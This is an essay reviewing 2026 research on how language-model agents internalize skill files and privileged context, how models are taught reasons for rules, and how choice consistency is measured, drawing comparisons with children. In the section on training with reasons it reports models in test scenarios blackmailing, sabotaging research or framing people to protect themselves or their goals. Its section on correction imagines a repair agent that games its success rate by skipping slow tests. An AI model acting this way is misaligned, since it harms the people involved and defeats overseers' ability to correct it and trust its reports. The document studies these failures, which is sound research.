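*SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with every skill file in the agent's prompt and ends with none. Training has three equal stages. With *N* files in total, stage *s* allows at most *N*(3 − *s*)/2 in the prompt, rounded up. ALFWorld, a text world of household tasks, had six files, so the limit was six, then three, then zero. Every ten steps, the method tests the agent on tasks that match each file, both with skills and without. As in SIRI, Δ is the difference between the two results, here measured in success rates. The method keeps only the files with the highest positive Δ, up to the stage's limit.

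Without skills at test time, a model with 3 billion weights succeeded on 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 66.4% of tasks in the simulated shop WebShop, and correctly answered 40.8% of questions that required searching for information. A model trained with a similar method that never used skills reached 78.2%, 56.3% and 34.2%.

Lu and colleagues also trained agents that kept a full allowance of skills throughout training. These agents lost 12 to 13 points when the researchers took the skills away, much as a child might struggle if her father read her the list every morning until June and then stopped. The agent with the shrinking allowance scored slightly higher without skills (87.9%) than with them (86.3%).

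It's less clear that reducing the allowance gradually is what helped. In the last third of training, the agent practiced without any skills, as it would have to work in the test, and that practice may have been enough. The main comparison included constant allowances of six, three and zero, but no agent that went straight from six to zero. The choice of files clearly mattered, because unaided success fell to 62.9% when the researchers kept files at random instead of by Δ.

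During training, Δ rose and then fell. The skills made little difference at first because the agent hadn't learned to use them, and little at the end because it could manage without them. This looks rather like the rise and decline of private speech in children, but the similarity may be superficial. Lu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the shrinking allowance, and no one imposes a similar limit on children's private speech.

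### Telling aided from unaided success

*SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) objects that SKILL0 uses its comparison only to decide which files to keep. All attempts at a task within a single update have the same prompt, so the update treats a success that depended on the skill just like one that would have happened without it, and a schedule fixed in advance may remove the skill before the agent is ready. The paper calls this "internalization blindness".

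A father could solve the problem by covering the list on some mornings. SKILLC does much the same by mixing aided and unaided attempts at each task. Suppose all four aided attempts succeed but only one of the four unaided attempts does. Measured against the average of all eight, in standard deviations, the unaided success scores

(1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ 0.77

which is no more than each aided success gets. Measured only against the other unaided attempts, it scores

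(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73

SKILLC adds a score of this second kind, with a weight of 0.4, to a more ordinary one. It also shifts credit from aided to unaided attempts, and the shift grows with the gap between them. The shift disappears once the agent does as well without the skill as with it.

The same gap determines when a skill is removed. In training on ALFWorld, six kinds of task still had a skill at step 50, two at step 100 and none at step 150. Lin and colleagues present this timing as driven entirely by measurement, but their settings also capped the number of skills at six, then three, then zero.

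Lin and colleagues tested SKILLC with a 7-billion-weight model. Averaged over five runs, it succeeded without help on 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 74.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 85.9% and 70.9% for SKILL0. Without the paired attempts, the ALFWorld figure was 87.3%. The gains were uneven, with success at placing two objects rising from 55.5% to 88.9% and success at placing one falling from 100% to 88.5%. Lin and colleagues think the method retired some skills too early because skills made too little difference on the easy tasks to give a reliable signal.

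Their comparison also includes GiGPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses no skills and scored 90.8% on ALFWorld, so an agent can evidently become this reliable without internalizing written advice.

### Help for an agent that is stuck

Parents usually don't step in when they see a child managing alone. *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into training. The agent first attempts a task four times without help. The same model then reads these attempts and writes four candidate skills. Running the agent again to test every candidate would take a lot of compute, so the method scores them using the attempts it already has. The score measures how much each candidate, placed in the prompt, would raise the probability of the successful attempts and lower the probability of the failed ones. If the best score is above zero, that candidate goes into the prompt for four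 more attempts. Otherwise, the agent continues without help.

On ALFWorld, the agent nearly always received a skill when its first four attempts had failed, and rarely did when all four had succeeded. Success then rose by 21.1 points on tasks where every first attempt had failed and by 5.4 points where the results had been mixed, but fell by 2.3 points where every first attempt had succeeded. Part of this pattern was inevitable, since success could not fall below zero or rise above four out of four. The WebShop version, by contrast, needs a successful attempt to learn from, so it gave no help when the first four failed.

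To test internalization, Zhong and colleagues picked training tasks on which skills had helped early on, and later retested the agent on them without skills. Its unaided success rate had risen by 19.7 points on WebShop, 29.6 on ALFWorld, 65.0 on ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and 16.6 on τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations). The 95% interval for WebShop ran from 0.0 to 39.5, so the true gain there might be zero. The other intervals were well above zero.

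Ordinary practice would also have produced some of these gains, and no agent trained without skills took the same retest. Selecting tasks where help had made a difference also favors tasks where the agent had been unlucky without help, and its results on those would tend to improve anyway. In a more informative experiment, the model wrote skills but never used them in its attempts. Its final unaided scores were 90.3% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on WebShop, compared with 94.8% and 45.1% for the full method, so using the skills probably added about four points.

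Shi and colleagues' method, PATS, can increase help as well as reduce it. It starts with no advice, and after each update a second model reviews the agent's successes and failures. If the agent's running success rate on a kind of task is below 30%, the second model mainly adds advice. Between 30% and 85% it mainly rewrites what is there, and above 85% it merges and deletes. Shi and colleagues also trained agents with SKILL0 and with plain GRPO, and tested all of them without skills:

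| Model and tasks | GRPO | SKILL0 | PATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, ALFWorld | 67.9% | 57.6% | 80.7% |
| 1.5 billion weights, WebShop | 52.8% | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| 7 billion weights, ALFWorld | 71.7% | 78.1% | 89.3% |
| 7 billion weights, WebShop | 57.6% | 63.3% | 78.4% |

SKILL0 helped the larger model but made the smaller one perform worse than it did with no skills at all. One possible reason is that the smaller model was still learning to use the skills when the schedule removed them.

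The comparison with GRPO favors PATS because the PATS agents first had extra training on examples of using advice. With that training but no advice afterward, the smaller model reached 73.6% on ALFWorld, so the changing advice added about 7 points. Without the rewriting stage, the model scored 68.1%, lower than with no advice, so advice that no longer fits the learner's mistakes can apparently do harm.

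Shi and colleagues also tested for internalization more directly. They took 24 successful runs that the original model had produced with skills, and measured how much more probable those runs became when the skills were in the prompt. After 50 steps of training with skills, this difference had shrunk by 38%, as expected if the model was absorbing the skills. But the runs came from only two game files, and 16 of the 24 were attempts at the same task, so they limit this conclusion to those games. The scores in the table come from 140 household tasks and 500 shopping goals.

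The ranking of these methods is uncertain. SKILL0 with a 7-billion-weight model scored 89.8% on ALFWorld in Lu and colleagues' own tests, 85.9% in Lin and colleagues' and 78.1% in Shi and colleagues'. The setups differed, and the spread is larger than most of the gaps between rival methods. The results do support the claim that an agent can learn with help and then work as well without it, after at most a few days of training.

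### Depth, breadth and correction

The evidence gives little reason to believe that an agent trained for a day is less reliable on a kind of task than a child who has learned it over a year. After thousands of attempts, the agents kept their success rates when the help was removed. Whether this reliability lasts is an open question, because researchers usually test an agent as soon as training ends, while the girl's habit has to survive a summer holiday. An agent doesn't forget over the summer, but its next round of training might overwrite the habit. Researchers could check by training it on something unrelated and then repeating the test.

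A lack of breadth is a more serious weakness. After training with SkillScaffold, the agent succeeded on 96.2% of new ScienceWorld tasks of the kinds it had practiced, but on only 48.8% of tasks of related kinds, such as testing whether an unknown material conducts electricity. This gives reason to doubt that reliability in one kind of work will spread to others. But a child needs years to gain breadth only because she can't be in more than one place at a time. Developers can run an agent in a thousand settings at once, so they need varied tasks, and more calendar time would add nothing by itself.

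Correction is harder to speed up. PATS includes a reviewer, which was called 831 times in one training run, with an average wait of about three seconds. But its instructions were to find advice that would raise the success rate. If the repair agent learned to run only the tests that finish quickly, and its success rate stayed high, nothing in those instructions would lead the reviewer to flag the problem. It might be discovered months later, when a customer hit a bug that one of the slow tests would have caught.

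Unlike parents, developers can save copies of a model during training and go back to an earlier one, but they still have to find out that something is wrong. This matters most for claims about a model's aims, because a mistaken aim can produce the right behavior in every situation that training included. A child's family, teachers and friends have years to see her in situations nobody planned. A company could get some of that time by giving a new agent limited work for several months and letting the people who deal with the results send it back for retraining.

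## Learning from help the student never sees

For most of the school year, the girl could read the list while she packed. She could ask why the water bottle was on it, and she could see that the list had fallen off the door. A distilled student can do none of this, because it learns to act as if it had read the list without ever being shown that a list existed.

The checklist is an example of privileged context, meaning information that the teacher has during training but the student lacks in use. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Vapnik and Vashist. For agents, *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) counts reference solutions, hindsight about the model's own failures, and task-specific guidance as privileged context. The term therefore covers both a checklist and a finished solution, but a student is much better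 placed to work without the checklist than without the solution.

### How much the help gives away

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, define how much a context reveals as the drop in uncertainty about the right answer:

I(*y*\*; *c* | *x*) = H(*y*\* | *x*) − H(*y*\* | *x*, *c*)

Here *x* is the task, *c* is the privileged context and *y*\* is an ideal correct response. The vertical bar means "given". H(*y*\* | *x*) is the uncertainty about the correct response for someone who has only the task, and H(*y*\* | *x*, *c*) is the uncertainty left when they also have the context. I is the difference between them.

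Suppose a software fault is equally likely to be in any of eight files, and the right answer is the name of the faulty file. The uncertainty is then 3 bits. A hint that narrows the choice to two files leaves 1 bit, so it reveals 2 bits. A finished repair reveals all 3. The checklist reveals nothing, because it is the same whichever file is at fault.

In principle, a student can reproduce the effect of the checklist perfectly, because the teacher had the same checklist on every job. The finished repair, however, differs from job to job. If the student can't work out the repair itself, the best it can do under forward KL is to average the teacher's probabilities over all the repairs the teacher might have seen. A teacher that has the repair names the right file immediately, so the student would also learn to name a file immediately, but would be right one time in eight. A teacher without the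 repair would have searched the files first, and the student could have learned to do the same.

The file example is a simplification, but *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* cites one study that attributes failures in mathematics to this kind of averaging. It cites another in which providing a full solution did more harm than providing only the final answer.

### A teacher with the solution in view

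Kim and colleagues took 100 mathematics problems that a reasoning model with 7 billion weights solved between 12.5% and 50% of the time. They gave the model varying amounts of help and counted its uses of ten words that often express uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

| What the model had besides the problem | Score | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
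| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without the reasoning behind it | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Its own earlier answer, written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full solution, responses were about one-seventh as long and had about one twenty-first as many uncertainty words, so these words became rarer even relative to length. Kim and colleagues inferred the order of these conditions without computing I for them. Their inequalities prove only that the full solution reveals at least as much as either of the two weaker kinds of help.

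They then fine-tuned the model on its own correct responses. One training set had 800 responses the model wrote without help, and the other had 800 it wrote with the full solution in view. The test problems came from mathematics competitions, including the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME24).

| Test | Original model | Trained on unaided responses | Trained on solution-guided responses |
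|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.79 | 51.04 | 20.21 |
| AIME25 | 37.92 | 40.00 | 12.71 |
| AMC23 | 89.06 | 87.66 | 57.03 |
| MATH500 | 92.19 | 90.93 | 65.52 |

Every response in both sets was correct, so a developer who kept only successful runs would have accepted all 1,600, including the half that would have badly damaged the model.

Training on the student's own attempts did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues used SDPO, a form of on-policy context distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student. When the teacher was given the full solution, the 7-billion-weight model's AIME24 score fell by about 40%, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. SDPO did less damage when the reasoning was removed from the solution. It did more when the teacher was updated along with the student, apparently because the student had learned to express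 less doubt and the updated teacher then expressed even less.

These comparisons don't show whether the loss of uncertainty words caused the decline or only accompanied it. Kim and colleagues therefore ran GRPO with a penalty on those words, even in correct answers. Scores fell, but less than under SDPO. Kim and colleagues suggest the drop was smaller because a list of words misses other ways of expressing doubt. But the penalty also shortened the responses, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of having less room to think.

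### Where the method helps

Earlier work found that SDPO beat GRPO on science questions, tool use and coding, with much shorter responses. Kim and colleagues think their own results differed because their problems were more varied. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, and the coding study used the same 131 problems for training and testing. Their own mathematics set had 14,000 problems, and they tested on new ones. When they cut the training set to 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it began to fall behind GRPO.

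Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, retested the favorable domains. They trained models on half of the coding problems and tested them on the other half. On the test problems, GRPO improved three models by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO changed them by −2.5, −0.5 and −9.9. In chemistry, SDPO raised accuracy from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for GRPO. But the same SDPO training lowered average accuracy in the other four domains by 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 1.6. SDPO training on biology, physics or materials science also hurt performance in other domains, but training on tool use did not.

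Adhinarta and colleagues also found that showing the teacher a solution can limit the student's improvement even when the solution reveals nothing about the answer, which doesn't fit the idea that harm depends on how much the context reveals. They used a related method for mathematics, in which the teacher reasoned at length before answering and the student normally did not. They gave the teacher the right solution, the solution to a different problem, or no solution. The student's average score on three competitions rose from 19.3% to 33.1% with the right solution, 33.2% with the irrelevant one, and 44.6% with none.

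Perhaps any polished solution in the prompt leads the teacher to write the same way, without the false starts. But this result comes from one model, and the scores with irrelevant solutions varied by several points between runs. When the same students could reason at length in the test, all three groups scored about 65%.

*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) similarly concludes that privileged solutions control how much a model reasons and transfer little knowledge. In its experiment with a stronger teacher and a smaller student, distillation helped whether or not the teacher saw solutions, but the student's reasoning was shorter and its scores were lower when the teacher did. However, *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that full solutions helped in two settings and hurt in a third.

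### What a written doubt does

A companion paper by the same group offers an explanation for why words like "wait" can matter so much. A language model builds each step on the text it has already written, so if that text contains an unnoticed error, the steps after it can look orderly and still lead to a wrong answer. Writing down a doubt can lead the model to go back and check its earlier steps.

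Kim, Luo and colleagues tested this on failed attempts by two models that rarely question their own work (*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, 2026). They cut each attempt off partway and let the model continue, sometimes after inserting a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" With such a phrase, around 15% of the failed attempts reached the right answer, even though the phrase gave no clue about what was wrong. When they kept the first 90% of an attempt and added no phrase, the model almost never recovered.

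In four reasoning models, an average of only 24% of the doubts that arose without a visible error were about reasoning that was actually wrong. Running all the tests also finds nothing most of the time, but the habit is worthwhile because a few runs do find a problem. A teacher that already has the answer can skip the check every time and still get the answer right.

In another experiment, the researchers told each of five models to reason without expressing doubt, kept 800 correct responses, deleted the instruction and fine-tuned the model on those responses. On AIME24, which has only 30 problems, the largest model's score fell from 80.0 (24 correct answers) to 43.3 (13 correct), and a smaller model's fell from 50.0 to 30.0.

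The deleted instruction contained no information about any answer, so by the measure above, I(*y*\*; *c* | *x*), it should have been harmless. That measure therefore can't be the whole explanation. It may be more useful to ask what a teacher stops doing because of the context, whether or not the context contains the answer. This is an inference from the two sets of experiments, neither of which tested it directly.

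The danger for agents may also be smaller than these results suggest. A model solving a mathematics problem without tools has only its own text to go on, whereas a repair agent also gets feedback from the computer. Kim and colleagues point out that this feedback can expose an error even when the model has written nothing to express doubt. But the agent has to seek out the feedback, and SkillCore's students had largely stopped loading even the skills they needed.

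### Instructions instead of answers

If giving the teacher answers is risky, developers could give it general advice instead. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, ranks privileged information by how far it presupposes the solution. It places worked solutions among the riskier kinds because a student may memorize them. Yu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested general advice in *Instruct, Not Answer*.

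Their models translated short texts into formal logic, and a program then determined whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. A small student often made formatting errors, such as writing the same relation as "like" in one line and "likes" in another, which the program treats as two relations. The researchers gave a larger teacher either the correct translation of each problem or the same short instruction for every problem, such as using one name for each concept.

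Students tried each problem eight times, and their consistency score is the chance that four of those tries, drawn at random, would all be right. Six correct tries out of eight earn only 15/70, or 0.21. The table shows how many points this score changed compared with students whose teacher had no extra help. All the students trained on ProofWriter problems and were tested on ProverQA problems.

| Teacher | Teacher had the correct translations | Teacher had one instruction |
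|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | −14.2 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | −13.8 | +3.3 |
| Olmo3, 32 billion weights | −10.0 | +6.4 |

A well-chosen instruction beat correct translations on unfamiliar problem sets in seven of eight experiments, by 4 to 17 points. On problems like those in training, the two usually helped about equally. Correct translations did better on a set where the student made few formatting errors, so there was less for the instructions to fix.

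The naming instruction did not help the small student when it was in the student's own prompt, and on ProverQA it lowered the untrained student's accuracy by 2.4 points. Yet a student whose larger teacher had the instruction became more consistent. The student learned from a teacher that could make better use of the instruction, rather than taking over a scaffold that had once supported it. The share of a scaffold's benefit that survives training, (*t* − *b*) / (*s* − *b*), isn't meaningful here because the scaffold gave the untrained student no benefit.

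The evidence covers only one kind of task. The researchers also wrote their instructions after studying the student's mistakes, and chose which instructions to highlight partly by how well they worked. The result is still encouraging for the company with the repair agent, because its checklist is much more like a formatting instruction than a finished repair.

The company might still have trouble if it later put the checklist back. The girl can reread her list without packing any worse, but distilled students often did worse when their old context returned. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training, which corrects only what the student does without the context. When they added a penalty for differences between the student's behavior with and without the context, the share of correct answers that became wrong when the context was restored fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points.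 Working without a scaffold and working well with it are evidently separate skills for a model, and developers may need to train both.

### Asking why

The girl's checklist includes a water bottle but not the reason for bringing it. If she asks, her father might tell her that the school fountain is broken. She would then know that she can stop bringing the bottle once the fountain is fixed, which isn't on the list.

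Preschoolers do seem to want this kind of information. In conversations that the psychologists Frazier, Gelman and Wellman analyzed in 2009, children who asked why and got an explanation tended to agree or ask a further question. When the reply contained no explanation, they tended to ask again or suggest one themselves.

Giving children a reason for a rule may also help them follow it when nobody is watching. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Ross Parke punished boys for reaching for certain toys and then left each boy alone with them. Boys who had also heard a reason for the rule touched the toys less. The experiment tested only one rule over a short time, so it doesn't show that a reason helps a child behave well in a different situation.

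A student model in ordinary distillation cannot ask for reasons, but developers can include them in the training text.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic tries to do this for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue there that good judgment and a few well-understood rules tend to generalize better than rules "imposed as unexplained constraints". They worry that even a narrow rule can teach a model something broad about itself. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. They keep firm rules for a few cases where mistakes would be very harmful.

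Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes the earlier version as a list of standalone principles. Claude uses the new document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, so the document's reasons can enter the training data instead of being left out like the checklist. Anthropic also invites Claude to question the constitution and collects comments from current models. This is a little like a child asking why, except that the answer may come in a later version of the document and reach a later model.

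The constitution states an aim, so experiments are needed to test whether reasons improve generalization. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind 22% of the time. After it was fine-tuned on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, the rate was still 15%.

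They then generated new conversations with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to be honest and open about uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant's actions were as acceptable as before, but its responses more often discussed the ethical reasons for them. Training on these conversations reduced the rate to about 3%. As in context distillation, the student never saw the instructions, but the responses it learned from still contained the reasons.

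A different kind of data, conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the results as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

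That rewriting could have improved the responses in many ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, come closer to isolating it by keeping the demonstrations the same and changing only the reasons. They trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One copy's documents explained them by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

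The demonstrations alone could not have produced this difference. Similarly, if the repair agent's student learns to run every test, how it extends that habit might depend on whether its training text connects the tests with working software or with a good-looking report.

Detailed rules can also help without explanations. Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with two longer versions of about equal length, one that added explanations and one that added many detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct in the agent scenarios. Explanations were better at preventing one particular failure, in which the model twisted a safety rule to justify doing harm. The rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules in one model, and from 6% to 0% and 2%, respectively, in another.

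Both studies come from Anthropic or its fellowship program and cover a limited set of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues also report that models trained on documents about the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn the reasons for a rule and attribute them to a character without fully presenting them as its own.

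## Whether internalized scaffolds make behavior more coherent

A repair agent that learns to run all its tests without the checklist has become more reliable at that kind of job, but not necessarily more coherent. It might still admit to unfinished work when doing a repair but hide it when booking travel. An agent that never ran the tests could also be consistent, but it would be useless.

Researchers who distill scaffolds into agents mostly report how well the agents do without the scaffolds on the kinds of tasks they were trained on, and sometimes check that the agents kept their other abilities. Yu and colleagues' consistency score for logic problems comes closer to measuring coherence, but it only measures how reliably a student model gets the same problem right.

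Task scores can also fail to reflect changes in a model's values. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained teacher models on opinion data, then trained student models on the teachers' work on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics problems, without any opinion questions. The students picked up the teachers' value preferences, although their accuracy on the tasks did not consistently improve. Picking up a preference isn't the same as becoming more coherent, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed either change.

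### Contradictory snack choices

Economists can test whether a person's choices fit one stable set of preferences without knowing what those preferences are. Suppose a child chooses snacks from two menus. From the first, she takes 3 bags of chips and 2 boxes of juice, though she could have had 2 bags and 4 boxes. From the second, she takes 2 bags and 3 boxes, though she could have had 4 bags and 2 boxes.

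If she always likes having more of either snack, no ranking of the snack combinations fits both choices. She first chose (3, 2) over (2, 4), which is better than (2, 3), so she must prefer (3, 2) to (2, 3). She then chose (2, 3) over (4, 2), which is better than (3, 2), so she must prefer (2, 3) to (3, 2).

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only in a chain of several choices. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that a person's choices from a set of budgets satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function could have produced them. A utility function scores every bundle, and the person always picks the affordable bundle with the highest score.

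The pair of menus above comes from *GARP for Kids* (2001), in which Harbaugh, Krause and Berry gave children and undergraduates 11 menus of chips and juice. Each person kept their choice from one menu, which the researchers picked afterward.

| Group | People | Average number of the 11 choices that contradicted another | People with no contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders, about 7 | 31 | 4.3 | 26% |
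| Sixth graders, about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Simulated random choices | – | 8.3 | 2% |

Even the seven-year-olds were much more consistent than chance, and nearly all the improvement came before age 11. But the size of the improvement depends on the measure. An efficiency index, which estimates the share of the budget a person did not waste through contradictions, averaged 0.93 for the second graders and 0.94 for the undergraduates. The younger children contradicted themselves more often, but mostly in ways that wasted little of their budget.

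Harbaugh and colleagues warn that a harder test might reveal improvement after age 11. The length of a test alone makes a big difference to the results. In an experiment that Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) reanalyze in *GARP-EFM*, people made 50 choices among three goods, and only 20 of 154 avoided every contradiction.

*Exploring Choice Errors in Children* (Caliari, Dardanoni and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler test, in which primary school children picked a favorite pen or pencil from every possible subset of four. About half of the children failed the study's consistency tests, though 10- and 11-year-olds came close to adult error rates on some tasks. Caliari and colleagues model the errors as a failure to consider every option. If that is right, some of the improvement with age is in attention, and the children's preferences may have been fairly stable all along. Executive function also improves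 quickly in these years, so better consistency with age is weak evidence that children have internalized anything.

Harbaugh and colleagues first tried the test on economics faculty and graduate students, who knew the theory and cared more about avoiding embarrassing contradictions than about getting particular snacks. Most of them chose bundles at the ends of the menus because they knew this would keep their choices consistent. In a sense they had internalized the test itself, so their scores were useless as evidence about their tastes. A model trained on consistency tests might learn a similar trick.

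### A year of school and a gift of sports cards

To separate the effects of outside support from those of growing up, researchers have to give the support to only some people. In 2012 the economist Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues did this with girls in 33 secondary schools in Malawi. Girls in randomly chosen classrooms had their tuition and fees paid for a year and received a small stipend, together worth about $70 per girl. Four years later, the researchers measured how consistently the girls allocated money between safe and risky payments and between earlier and later ones.

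J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi* gives results for 2,812 girls who had been in ninth or tenth grade. (J-PAL is a research network that specializes in randomized trials.) Among the ninth graders, financial support raised consistency by 3.3 percentage points on the risk exercise and 3.1 on the timing exercise. It also made them 8.3 points less likely to drop out and 14.1 points more likely to pass a national exam. The tenth graders improved neither in school nor in consistency, which suggests that schooling, rather than the money alone, made the ninth graders more consistent. Changes in cognitive ability, personality and economic preferences explained about a third of the ninth graders' gain in consistency.

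Not every increase in schooling has this effect. Caliari and colleagues cite a study that found no significant change in the quality of people's decisions after England raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16. They suggest that help may have to come earlier in childhood, but the Malawian girls were already in secondary school.

Trading is another candidate. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, gave the chips-and-juice test to children aged 6 to 18 at a shopping mall hosting a sports card show. Of those who traded cards, 66% were fully consistent, compared with 34% of the others. Because more consistent children may be drawn to trading, the researchers gave some of the non-traders, chosen by the hour of their visit, about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia. Seven months later, the children who came back took the test again with gum and candy bars.

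Children who had received the gift and used it to trade made on average 1.93 fewer contradictory choices than before, while those who had received nothing and stayed out of the market made 0.09 more. The difference was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (*p* = 0.08). List and Millimet attribute about half of the original gap between traders and non-traders to the kind of child who trades. Their estimates were much less precise when they relied only on who had been offered the gift, and only 104 of the 277 children returned. Still, this is some evidence that experience in one activity can make choices more consistent in another, and the coherence argument depends on that kind of transfer.

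It is doubtful that the children internalized the market's discipline. A market could act as a scaffold because a child who swaps card A for B, B for C, and then pays to get A back will notice that she has lost money. If she had internalized that discipline, she would stay consistent after leaving the market. The 19 children who became regular traders made 3.58 fewer contradictory choices on average. The 21 who traded away their gifts and then stopped made only 0.43 fewer, close to the result for children who never traded. So the children who left the market kept little of the benefit, though they also had less practice, and children chose for themselves whether to continue.

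The Malawian girls kept a benefit for years after the payments ended. But the payments were a scaffold for staying in school, not a routine for making consistent choices that was later withdrawn. The girls may have chosen more consistently because they had become better at arithmetic or at concentrating on an unfamiliar exercise. The trial supports the broad claim that outside help can leave people more consistent, but it provides little evidence of how this happens.

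### How far to trust the scores

Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, examined eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and used a standard that rates values below 0.5 as poor and those between 0.5 and 0.75 as moderate. When 148 adults took the same tests twice in one session, the reliability of the efficiency index was between 0.43 and 0.52. Scores from different layouts of the same kind of choice agreed even less, at about 0.4.

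The cause seems to be that most people are about equally consistent, so even small errors blur the differences between them. The group's average predicted a person's next score about twice as well as that person's own last score did. This is a serious problem for ranking individuals but matters less for randomized comparisons of large groups, and Nitsch and colleagues recommend experiments that deliberately create larger differences. The Malawi result is therefore more believable than a correlation between individual girls' scores and their personalities would be, though its gain of about three points is small.

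Researchers can reduce random error far more with a model than with a seven-year-old, because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired.

### When models make inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They ran models at least 30 times on each question and split the error into two parts:

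error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and it approaches 1 if the mistakes follow no pattern.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights. All date from 2025, so current models may behave differently. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repair, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

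Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder problems take longer and might have explained this, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same problem. Runs of above-average length were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. Yet when models were given a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. A run may become long because the model's reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case the extra length is a result of the problem rather than its cause.

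Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although that trend was noisy.

In one of their smaller experiments, which is close to training on trajectories, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to copy the recorded steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function, then let each network continue from its own steps. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If agents are similar, copying good runs could do more to teach an agent the right goal than to make its long runs consistent.

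### A student that learns from a vote

A common scaffold runs a model five times on the same question and returns the most frequent answer. If a student model learns to reproduce the vote's result in a single run, its behavior should become more uniform, but its error-incoherence may go up or down.

Take a question with two possible answers. The Brier error is the squared distance between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones. An answer that puts everything on the wrong option has an error of (0 − 1)² + (1 − 0)² = 2, and a right answer has an error of 0. If the model is wrong in a share *q* of its runs, then

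error = 2*q*

bias² = 2*q*²

variance = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

error-incoherence = 1 − *q*

The vote is wrong if at least three of the five runs are wrong, which has a probability of

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

With *q* = 0.6, this is 0.683. The table compares the original model with a student that matches the vote exactly, on one question the model usually gets wrong and one it usually gets right.

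| | Wrong | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually wrong: original model | 60.0% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Usually wrong: student | 68.3% | 1.37 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Usually right: original model | 40.0% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Usually right: student | 31.7% | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

A vote strengthens whatever the majority already favors. On the first question the majority is wrong, so the student makes the same mistake more often, and its error-incoherence falls as it becomes less accurate. On the second question the student is right more often. Its remaining mistakes depart from a mostly correct pattern, so variance makes up a larger share of its error.

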